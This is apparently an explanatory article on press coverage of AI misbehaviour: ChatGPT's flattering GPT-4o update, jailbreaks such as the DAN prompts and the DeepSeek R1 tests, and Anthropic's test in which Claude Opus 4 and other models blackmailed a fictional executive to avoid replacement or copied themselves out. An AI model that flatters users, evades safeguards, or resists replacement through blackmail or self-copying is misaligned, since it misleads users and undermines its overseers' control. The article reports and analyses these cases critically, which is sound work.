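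João Magalhães and Rik Smit reached a similar view by studying how three newspapers discussed AI between June 2020 and September 2023: *The New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found less hype than critics had claimed, and frequent comparisons with nuclear weapons or climate change. The idea that AI's impact is unavoidable but its course uncertain recurred in all three papers. Magalhães argues that by presenting AI as inevitable, journalists "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech", even though they hadn't systematically hyped it. He would have liked more space for people who want to resist the technology. Not everyone will share this political judgement, but it shows how a newspaper can publish many fearful stories about AI without questioning the companies' plans.

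### Newsletters, podcasts and misbehaviour

No one appears to have done a content analysis of AI newsletters, daily AI shows, or stories specifically about model misbehaviour. Anthis and colleagues say that large-scale study of AI discourse "remains relatively small". Their own work examines how people make sense of AI in general, using newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024, along with 57 interviews.

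The closest thing to a podcast study is *Why They Disagree*, for which Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) collected transcripts of all but two of the first 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. They chose it because guests explain their reasoning for two or three hours at a time, which helps in tracing why people disagree about AI risk. Such a long interview show is a poor guide to how a daily programme covers that morning's incident.

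*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the best source for comparing media, although it covers only language models in health. Its sample is 21,773 items from news outlets, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit, dating from December 2022 to December 2024. The news was neutral in tone on average, and YouTube and TikTok were the most positive. Most items in every channel focused on a particular case. News reports placed events in a wider context more often than the other channels did, but only 31.5% of the time. When people discussed risks at all, they mostly discussed wrong or unreliable information, and they rarely explained that these models generate text instead of looking facts up. An audience that hears about one wrong answer at a time, without learning how the model produced it, will find it easier to see each one as a bug than as a sign of a general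 weakness.

These studies offer limited evidence about recent cases because most of their samples end in 2024, before OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, before Anthropic published the blackmail test and well before the agent incidents of 2026. The study of 20,000 headlines does include the spring of 2025, when the first two happened. Coverage in that sample peaked in October 2024 and January 2025, then gradually declined towards the middle of 2025, and none of the study's five themes is about models misbehaving. Two of the best-known misbehaviour stories of 2025 therefore didn't visibly change the overall pattern of coverage.

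Newsletters may well differ from newspapers here. The Rundown's template requires a "Why it matters" paragraph under every story, which could lead its writers to draw a general lesson where a news agency would only report the fault. A three-sentence summary in TLDR, however, may have no room for a lesson. A researcher could test this without much work by searching the newsletters' online archives for every item about a list of known incidents and having two people sort the items by frame.

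## How was ChatGPT's sycophancy reported in 2025 and after?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, too flattering. Most reporters treated the episode as a bug. By the end of the year, news coverage linked sycophancy to delusions, suicides and lawsuits, although the update has less to do with those deaths than the order of events suggests.

### The update and the rollback

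OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). The Decoder (2025) noted that there was no official changelog. Altman said the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality, but on 25 April he admitted that "it glazes too much" (slang for gushing with praise) and promised a fix.

Over the weekend, users posted screenshots on Reddit and X. VentureBeat (2025) described the best-known one, in which ChatGPT praised a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Other examples were more troubling. Superhuman's digest newsletter for professionals, in the issue *Alibaba drops Qwen 3*, mentioned a user who claimed that ChatGPT had encouraged them to stop taking medication. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company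 DeepLearning.AI, cited a Bloomberg report about a user who feigned an eating disorder and received affirmations celebrating hunger. Several of these users were joking or testing the model, so their screenshots are evidence of what it would write to a vulnerable person, but not that it had harmed one.

On Sunday 27 April, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", which implies that the trouble started before the update OpenAI withdrew. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. The new prompt, quoted by Goldman (2025) in *Fortune*'s newsletter, told the model to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. PC Gamer (2025) wrote that the rollback came 48 hours after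 release, and Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* also said Altman rescinded the update after two days. But on Sunday he had only promised fixes, so both articles made the company look faster than it was.

OpenAI published two explanations. In one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin" and mentioned that several journalists had already contacted him about the story.

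The second explanation, on 2 May, was more damaging. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and in the post called this "the wrong call". Towards AI's *TAI #151* covered this under the heading "OpenAI Overrode Concerns of Expert Testers". By OpenAI's account, the testers had not identified the flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The heading is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that the testers had identified the flattery.

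### How the newsletters and the press told it

Digests varied widely in how much attention they gave the story. The Rundown AI led with it. Superhuman put it in the email's opening greeting, above a main story about ChatGPT's new shopping features. AI Breakfast's *ChatGPT Integrates Online Shopping* (2025) combined the rollback and the shopping features in one item. TLDR AI's *Apple internal coding assistant, ChatGPT Sycophancy, Phi 4 Reasoning* (2025), published on 5 May, summarised a long post by Mowshowitz. Longer treatments included Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), VentureBeat's report on the rollback, and Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy*.

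| Outlet | Headline or opening | Lead source | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Rundown AI | "GPT-4o's new personality problem" | Users' complaints, Altman's post | Designing assistants to maximise user satisfaction | A first fix, with more that week |
| Superhuman | "ChatGPT is acting weird" | Users' posts | None given | A fix already shipped |
| AI Breakfast | "OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Update, Expands Shopping Features" | OpenAI and Altman | Reliance on short-term feedback | Rollback, better training, personalisation |
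| TLDR AI | "GPT-4o Is An Absurd Sycophant" | Mowshowitz's post | Pursuit of engagement, made worse by A/B tests | Fixes promised by Altman |
| Engadget | "OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo" | Altman's post, OpenAI's first explanation | Too much weight on short-term feedback | Rollback, new training methods, more user testing |
| VentureBeat | "OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong" | OpenAI's first explanation | Short-term feedback, plus critics' concerns about engagement | Rollback, and audits written into customers' contracts |
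| Transformer | "The dangers of sycophancy" | OpenAI's first explanation, Mowshowitz | Too little testing before launch | More testing before launch |

Once OpenAI had published a cause, most outlets repeated it. They had little choice, because only OpenAI could see its own training data. Before then, reporters relied on guesses. A fairly good one came from the Vox writer Kelsey Piper, whom Fortune quoted on 29 April. She compared the update to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that won taste tests and then flopped. Piper guessed that people prefer flattering answers when they compare two side by side, but hate flattery when it is everywhere. OpenAI's second explanation supports the first part of her guess, since the people in its trial liked the new model.

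The bug frame was clearest in the shorter and funnier reports. CTV News, a Canadian broadcaster, called the behaviour "a quirk". Engadget's headline was a joke, although the article embedded an X post calling this the most misaligned model anyone had released. Willison (2025) used the frame deliberately. He was delighted by the level of detail in OpenAI's second post and likened it to a good report on a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug".

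VentureBeat recommended contract clauses and suggested that firms might move to models they can host themselves, probably because its readers include companies that buy AI. It also reported a warning from Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, that the same pressures applied to other companies' chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot.

Transformer framed the release as negligent within the week, months before the lawsuits. It called the release "extremely irresponsible" given how many people use ChatGPT. Its main concern was how the model had responded to people who appeared to be having psychotic episodes. OpenAI had not yet disclosed the testers' doubts, which would have strengthened the argument.

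The Rundown's "Why it matters" paragraph drew a general lesson, warning of a "very slippery slope for model development". TLDR AI's four-sentence summary also included a general lesson, taken from Mowshowitz. But it blamed "OpenAI's release of GPT-4o", though the model had been in ChatGPT for almost a year, and told readers that Altman had promised fixes, though OpenAI had finished the rollback days earlier. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025), updated on 6 May, also relied on Mowshowitz and said that OpenAI "may patch this issue". A digest that summarises a thoughtful post goes beyond the company's account, but a post written during an incident quickly goes out of date.

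### Why training on approval produces flattery

Whether "bug" was a fair description depends on how the flattery arose. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the relative weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

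An invented example shows how changing the weights can matter. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and approval has 0.2, the frank answer totals 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66, so training favours frankness. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4 while the answers stay the same, the totals are 0.68 and 0.72, so training favours flattery even though nobody asked for it.

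OpenAI gave a similar account of the update. It believed that the changes, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs-up data probably amplified the shift. It also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the explanation is plausible, but how much each change contributed is unknown.

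Approval is a poor guide to quality, partly because people give it before they see the results. Someone who clicks thumbs-up on praise for a business plan doesn't yet know whether the business will fail. Raters can also get the facts wrong or be won over by confident writing. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as tailoring answers to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of improving the answers. Researchers at Anthropic had already reported the problem in 2023, when they found sycophancy in five AI assistants and found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

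OpenAI's final check, an A/B test, had the same weakness. An A/B test gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who have the old one. OpenAI's measures included thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, so the good result was weak evidence that the update was safe to release. The testers who thought something was wrong were judging the model in a different way, so their opinion deserved more weight than it got.

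"Bug" is therefore a reasonable word for the update, since one release was clearly worse than the last and OpenAI could withdraw it, but it describes the cause badly. A programmer can fix a bug by removing the faulty code, whereas OpenAI can't stop caring whether people like ChatGPT's answers. Interconnects, a newsletter about how developers train models, called this kind of tuning "one of the unsolvable problems facing chatbots". Developers can go too far in either direction, and users disagree about where to stop. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told Reddit users that earlier efforts to stop ChatGPT making things up had produced models that hedged compulsively, and that some users had enjoyed the effusive personality.

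### Would anyone notice better flattery?

Esben Kran, who founded the safety research company Apart Research, drew a more alarming conclusion in an interview with VentureBeat after the rollback. He feared that developers had learned from the outcry and that "the exact same thing may be implemented" without the public noticing. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that warns of extreme risks from AI, made a similar point on X, saying that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was so bad at being sycophantic.

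In Kran's version, companies might do this knowingly, though the interview contains no evidence that any had. It could also happen without bad faith. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman that a developer who trains a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". If users complain only about gushing praise, developers will correct the gushing, and a model that quietly agrees with a mistaken user may continue to get good ratings. This is a reasonable prediction, but researchers can't test it using user complaints.

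Kran's own team had built a better test, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which used 660 prompts to look for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including sycophancy, in models from five companies. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4o had the lowest rate of sycophancy of any model tested "despite its recent disastrous update", but the researchers had posted their paper on 13 March, six weeks before the update came out. The result shows how quickly a good score can go out of date when a company changes a model without changing its name. Kran also had a stake in the subject, since his new venture, Seldon, funds AI safety start-ups, though that doesn't make his warning wrong.

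### Delusions, deaths and lawsuits

Within days of the rollback, *Rolling Stone* reported on people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, some of them well before the update. In June, Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* described users whose long conversations with the chatbot had drawn them into delusions. Hill's article prompted Georgetown Law's brief of 30 July, which used the April update to explain sycophancy and looked for areas that might need "further scrutiny or oversight". Journalists and lawyers were now asking what OpenAI owed to vulnerable users.

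On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months, and that OpenAI cut short safety testing to launch the model in May 2024. In November, lawyers filed seven more suits in California, four of them over suicides and the others over delusions and psychological harm. These suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

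In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death, saying that he had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. By the end of that year, no court had decided whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

The dates don't support attributing these cases to the April update. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released it. The warnings alleged in the November suits concern the original launch in 2024, while the doubts OpenAI has acknowledged concern the update almost a year later. A report that confuses these warnings with those doubts would lead readers to think OpenAI has admitted something it disputes.

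OpenAI's admissions are still serious. In its second explanation, it said that the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. It also said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which hadn't been a primary focus. To prove negligence, a family has to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The explanation is some evidence on the first point, at least for the update. It doesn't help much with the second, because even a transcript can't show what the person would have done without ChatGPT.

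### New release tests and later measurements

OpenAI promised to change how it approves models. Before the update, its checks for invented facts and deception mostly tracked progress and didn't block a launch. It said it would now hold a model back for either problem, or for poor reliability or personality, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even small updates with their known limitations.

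If OpenAI had followed the first of these rules in April, it might well have held the update back. But the post gave no score at which a model would fail, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the company follows the rule. About two weeks after the rollback, Futurism wrote that there was little evidence that anything had been fixed.

Later figures suggest that training can reduce flattery without getting rid of it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic answers had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. In May 2026 Willison quoted an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The study found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because OpenAI's come from a test built to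 elicit flattery and Anthropic's come from ordinary use. Anthropic's breakdown is more useful to a reporter than a single average, since a model can seem fairly honest overall and still agree far too readily with someone who believes they have had a revelation.

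## How are jailbreaks reported?

Reporters usually frame jailbreaks as a security problem, in which someone clever gets past a chatbot's safeguards and the company then fixes the flaw. But a reader could follow these stories for years without learning whether developers can make safeguards reliable or can only repair them after each failure.

### The DAN prompts

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Reddit users began sharing prompts that got the chatbot to answer questions it was supposed to refuse. They called the result DAN, for "Do Anything Now". Some outlets learned of the posts through the broadcaster CNBC. Neowin, a technology news site, summarised CNBC's report, and Tangermann's *Devious Hack Unlocks Deranged Alter Ego of ChatGPT* credited CNBC with spotting the story first.

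Much of the coverage was light-hearted. Tangermann called the method "hilarious", and Neowin credited "enterprising folks". Vice compared it to unlocking an iPhone to run apps that Apple hasn't approved, and reported that people had made the chatbot produce slurs and conspiracy theories. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) described a 22-year-old student who had got ChatGPT to give its thoughts on Hitler. Fortune (2023) interviewed Albert, who ran a newsletter with several thousand followers and a website where visitors voted jailbreaks up or down. He said that a successful jailbreak felt like unlocking the next level of a video game.

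Joking about jailbreaks was reasonable while the worst they produced was offensive text. But "evil twin" and "alter ego" suggest a second, hidden ChatGPT, when the same model was responding to a different input. The jokes also distracted from the more important fact that amateurs typing ordinary English could get around training that OpenAI had done with some care.

### DeepSeek R1 and the 100% figure

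On 31 January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of the model's safeguards. They took 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful behaviours, and ran a program that searched for a jailbreak for each one. The program succeeded on all 50 requests with R1 and on 26% with OpenAI's o1-preview.

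In *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, Dyos (2025) wrote that the researchers used "50 common 'jailbreak' prompts" and that R1 failed every test. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* said the chatbot "took the bait on all 50 attempts", and SecurityWeek also reported that every attempt worked.

All three got the denominator wrong. The 50 items were harmful requests, and Cisco defined its success rate as the percentage of them "for which jailbreaks were found". The program may have tried many wordings of a request before one worked, and Cisco's post doesn't give the number of attempts. The reporters' mistake is partly understandable, because Cisco itself wrote in its summary that R1 had "failed to block a single harmful prompt".

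The choice of denominator can change a figure enormously. Suppose an attack succeeds in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next. Each attempt has a 0.98 chance of failing, so the chance that 100 in a row all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A report may truthfully print either 2% or 87%. If testers make 100 attempts at each of 50 requests, they can choose between three results:

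| What the testers count | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 100 of 5,000, or 2% |
| Requests for which at least one attempt succeeds | About 43 of 50, or 87% |
| Models that fail at least once | One of one, or 100% |

With 500 attempts per request, the testers would almost certainly succeed on all 50 requests, and could report a 100% success rate for an attack that fails 98% of the time. R1 probably blocked a much smaller share of attempts. Cisco spent less than $50 on the whole assessment, which suggests that the program didn't need a huge number of attempts.

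Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. But an average of 2% could mean that the attack always works on two requests in 100 and never on the other 98, so repeating it gains nothing. To tell these cases apart, a reporter needs to ask how many attempts the testers made and how the success rate changed as they made more.

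The comparison with other models was also less dramatic than the headlines. Gizmodo mentioned that Meta's Llama 3.1 had failed 96% of the time. That is 48 of 50 requests, two fewer than R1, and the difference could easily be luck. Dyos compared R1 only with o1-preview, which had the best result in the test. According to SecurityWeek, the remaining models failed between 36% and 96% of the time. A reader commenting under Cisco's post pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o hadn't done much better than R1.

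Three days after Cisco's post, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) agreed in *Illusory Safety* that R1's guardrails were easy to remove, but described the weakness as industry-wide. They said guardrails were also easy to remove from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, American models that customers could fine-tune (train further on their own examples). A story based on their work would have been about whether safeguards in any company's model survive fine-tuning, instead of about one careless Chinese firm.

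Two correct figures about the same model can differ widely, as they do for DeepSeek's later model V4-Pro. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, reported in *Security Stress Test* that the model blocked 100% of harmful requests when testers asked directly. When low-skill attackers tried to get around its safeguards, they succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the subject. A jailbreak published for the previous model still worked unchanged, so DeepSeek hadn't made the patch that the security frame leads readers to expect.

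### The hacking campaign that used Claude

The DeepSeek figures came from tests, but *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) described real misuse. Anthropic said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had jailbroken Claude and used it to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers broke into a handful of them. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September, banned the accounts and improved its filters.

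Anthropic's estimate that AI had done 80–90% of the work drew more attention than any other figure. In the full report, Anthropic put the human share at 10–20% of "total effort" but didn't explain how it calculated this. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, which would make the human share only about 3% or 4% of the time. The estimate may include planning and choosing targets, or it may count tasks instead of hours.

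Another number was wrong. Anthropic first wrote in its post that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second". The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second", a rate hundreds of times lower.

Fortune (2025) followed Anthropic's account closely and wrote that the company had "thwarted" the attack. BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* treated the account as a claim and mentioned sceptics who questioned the company's accuracy and motives. Other outlets gave critics more space. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quoted the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont, who complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that help other defenders recognise the same intruders. The Stack quoted a consultant who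 called it "90% Flex 10% Value". It also reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had told a US senator he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that some people thought the campaign confirmed existing fears, while others thought Anthropic's conclusions were misleading.

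The complaint about missing evidence is fair, since outsiders couldn't check how much of the hacking Claude had done by itself. Describing the report as publicity fits its content less well, because Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had invented data and claimed to have credentials that didn't work, which a company would be unlikely to advertise.

The safeguards got less attention than the argument about autonomy. Anthropic wrote that it trains Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour, and that the hackers deceived Claude for long enough to launch their campaign. But it didn't say how often Claude refused. Nobody outside the company can tell how many attempts the hackers needed, although this would be the most useful number for judging the safeguards. heise online came close to this issue when it quoted another expert, Dan Tentler, who doubted that the attackers could get models to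 do things that nobody else could.

### Who supplies the numbers?

Security companies have a commercial interest in alarming results. Cisco's post recommended "third-party guardrails" and mentioned its own product, AI Defense. Neither Dyos nor Gizmodo told readers that Cisco sells protection against the problem it found. Fortune (2025) and Gizmodo reported that two other security firms, Kela and Adversa AI, also published damaging test results for R1 at about the same time. Their agreement is some evidence that R1 was vulnerable, though all three firms stood to gain from that finding.

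A successful attack on a famous new model brings academics more publications and attention than a failed one. The Pennsylvania researchers conducted their study with Cisco, so a reporter couldn't treat the university as an independent check on the company.

Government institutes have nothing to sell, but they rely on developers' cooperation and answer to ministers who may want a thriving AI industry. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised two years of testing. The UK government's announcement said in one sentence that "huge strides are being made" and that every system tested remained vulnerable. The claim about vulnerability is a count of models, like the bottom row of the table, so it would be true even if attacks had become far harder. UKTN included both points in its headline, *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds*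 (2025). BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, chose the more worrying one for its headline, *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*.

Developers see both failed and successful attacks, so they could publish the best figures, but they also have the most to lose from doing so.

Even a tester with no stake in the result can mislead readers by publishing only one number. Cisco researchers Conley and Chang warned in *Proprietary Problems* (May 2026) that jailbreak success rates from single messages might not be enough to base security decisions on. The ranking changed when they also tested the models over several messages. A newsletter that uses one such figure to name the "safest" model could therefore pick the wrong one.

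### Can developers make safeguards reliable?

In June 2026 a disputed jailbreak led the US government to intervene. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. The order came three days after launch (Stan, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. The company had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

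Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, covered the return as a political story, describing a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* presented it as a technical fix, in which "a single safety filter" aimed at one technique had ended the standoff. The Decoder reported that the new filter also rejected harmless programming tasks more often, a drawback that readers won't know about if they hear only that the company fixed the problem.

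Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. These statements are compatible, because if exactly 1% of attempts got through and they were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also relies on several layers of defence, including monitoring, which can limit the number of attempts. In the earlier example of an attack that works 2% of the time, banning the attacker after ten attempts would cut the chance of success from 87% to 18%.

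The best case for the security frame is that defences improve and make attacks more expensive. The UK institute found that its testers were taking longer to find universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compared what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave way for under $300. Such a large difference under identical conditions suggests that weak safeguards are partly a company's choice. The cost of an attack is also more informative than a headline about another broken chatbot, because readers can use it to judge which attackers the safeguards are likely to stop.

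But a patch for one technique may do little against the next. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Making jailbreaks harder will discourage a bored student, but may not discourage a state-backed group like the one Anthropic described, and for the most dangerous requests one success could be enough to cause serious harm. Successful attacks also become more dangerous as models become more capable, even if the percentage that succeed stays the same. Specialist media sometimes discuss this larger problem. In September 2026, for example, a guest on CyberScoop's podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* explained how the attacks work.

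Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which could help reporters separate trivial jailbreaks from serious ones. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Fable 5 jailbreak would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. That measure is a sensible way to judge the immediate danger, and it also suits Anthropic, which had just lost its best model for 18 days over a jailbreak it considered minor. But a low score isn't evidence that the safeguards work, because even a harmless jailbreak has got past them.

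## How did the Claude blackmail test become a news story?

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4, often resorted to blackmail in one of its safety tests. Unlike in a jailbreak, nobody had asked the model to misbehave, and its threats never reached a real person. Anthropic had designed and run the test and published the result, so reporters mostly worked from a few paragraphs in a 120-page system card. Many of them included the main caveats, but several headlines could have been read as describing a real crime.

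### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic gave the model emails about its replacement and an engineer's affair, and used a system prompt to instruct it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

The best-known figure, blackmail in 84% of runs, comes from one version of the test in which the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but Anthropic didn't give the number.

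The 84% figure is the rate of blackmail when the model had only one alternative. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival ethically, such as by emailing pleas to decision-makers. To elicit blackmail, the researchers had to rule out those methods, so that "the model's only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement". The passage gives no figure for a version in which pleading might have worked, which would be more useful to anyone deciding whether to give the model an email account.

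Anthropic's own conclusions were fairly mild. The company found that such behaviour was hard to elicit and that the model reasoned openly about what it was doing. Anthropic found no sign of coherent hidden goals and didn't think its concerns amounted to "a major new risk".

### From the card to the headlines

Much of this detail appeared in the first day's coverage. Nolan's (2025) Fortune story, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, reported that the company was fictional and that testers had prompted the model to think about long-term consequences. The business site Quartz quoted the card directly, as did Willison on his blog. IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* mentioned that the model had no ethical alternatives, although under the subheading "When Claude Fought Back".

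Headlines had less room for qualifications. A reader who saw only The Decoder's "Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced" could easily have thought the engineer was a real Anthropic employee. Ynet's *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* went further, though the article explained the set-up properly. The target was a fictional engineer at a fictional company and hadn't created the model. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) also said the emails involved the model's "creators", but made clear that the emails were fictional. The privacy group EPIC later listed the Axios headline among examples of writing about AI as if it were human.

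The model's preference for milder means was harder to convey. Axios reported it as a sequence in which the model started with gentler steps before turning to blackmail, which makes it sound as if the model pleaded, got nowhere and escalated. Anthropic had mentioned the preference to explain why it had removed the milder options from the test.

A more serious mistake was to treat another result in the same card, which came from an early version of the model, as a finding about the released one. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research to test the early version. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other model it had studied, and advised against releasing that version. Anthropic thought the result was largely due to a fault that made the early version too willing to follow harmful instructions. It later mostly fixed the fault, but it had no results from Apollo's tests for the finished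 model. PC Gamer put Apollo's finding in its headline next to the 84% figure, as if both were about the released model. Improve the News, a digest that sets out rival interpretations of each story, also attributed the finding to "this model" in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 Found to Blackmail Developers in Tests*.

The Decoder appears to have merged two other tests. In one, the instructions told the model that it had already escaped from Anthropic's servers and should continue setting itself up. In the other, the model found evidence that Anthropic was about to retrain it for Wagner, the Russian militia, so it sent a copy of itself to an outside service and logged its ethical reasons. The article describes a model that believed it had escaped, made backups and documented its "ethical decisions" without being prompted. The Wagner evidence and the copying were both fictional, and Anthropic itself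 called the evidence implausible.

Few outlets presented the blackmail as an ordinary bug. Notebookcheck, a computer review site, came closest by calling it "an unusual failure mode" in a "narrow setup". Improve the News gave the opposing view that blackmail in 84% of cases was "much more than a quirky bug".

The details became even less accurate when people told such stories aloud. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told an audience at the Royal Institution in London that a chatbot had copied itself to another server after learning it would be replaced. "This has already happened," he said. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that Hinton said he had based the story on a paragraph in the Claude 4 system card. The article compares his story with transcripts from Apollo in which researchers had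 ordered a chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and explained how it might copy itself. The audience wasn't told about this scenario or the separate Wagner one.

Quanta also describes an earlier case in which the context was lost before the story reached journalists. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle, and got help by falsely claiming to be blind. But researchers had told the model to use TaskRabbit and given it an account and a false name. OpenAI left those prompts out of its system card, so Harari's version closely matched the official one. Claude's system card did include how the researchers had narrowed the model's choices.

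### Sixteen models and what the percentages mean

A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* extended the test to 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an agent that handled a fictional company's email. The person having the affair was now an executive, Kyle Johnson, who planned to wipe Alex at 5 p.m. that day.

The researchers varied whether another system was about to replace Alex and whether Alex had instructions to pursue a goal, such as serving American interests, that the company was abandoning. In the runs without a replacement, the emails made clear that nothing would replace Alex. The table gives the share of runs in which some of the models chose blackmail, out of 100 runs for each of the first two conditions.

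| Model | Goal conflict and threat of replacement | Threat of replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
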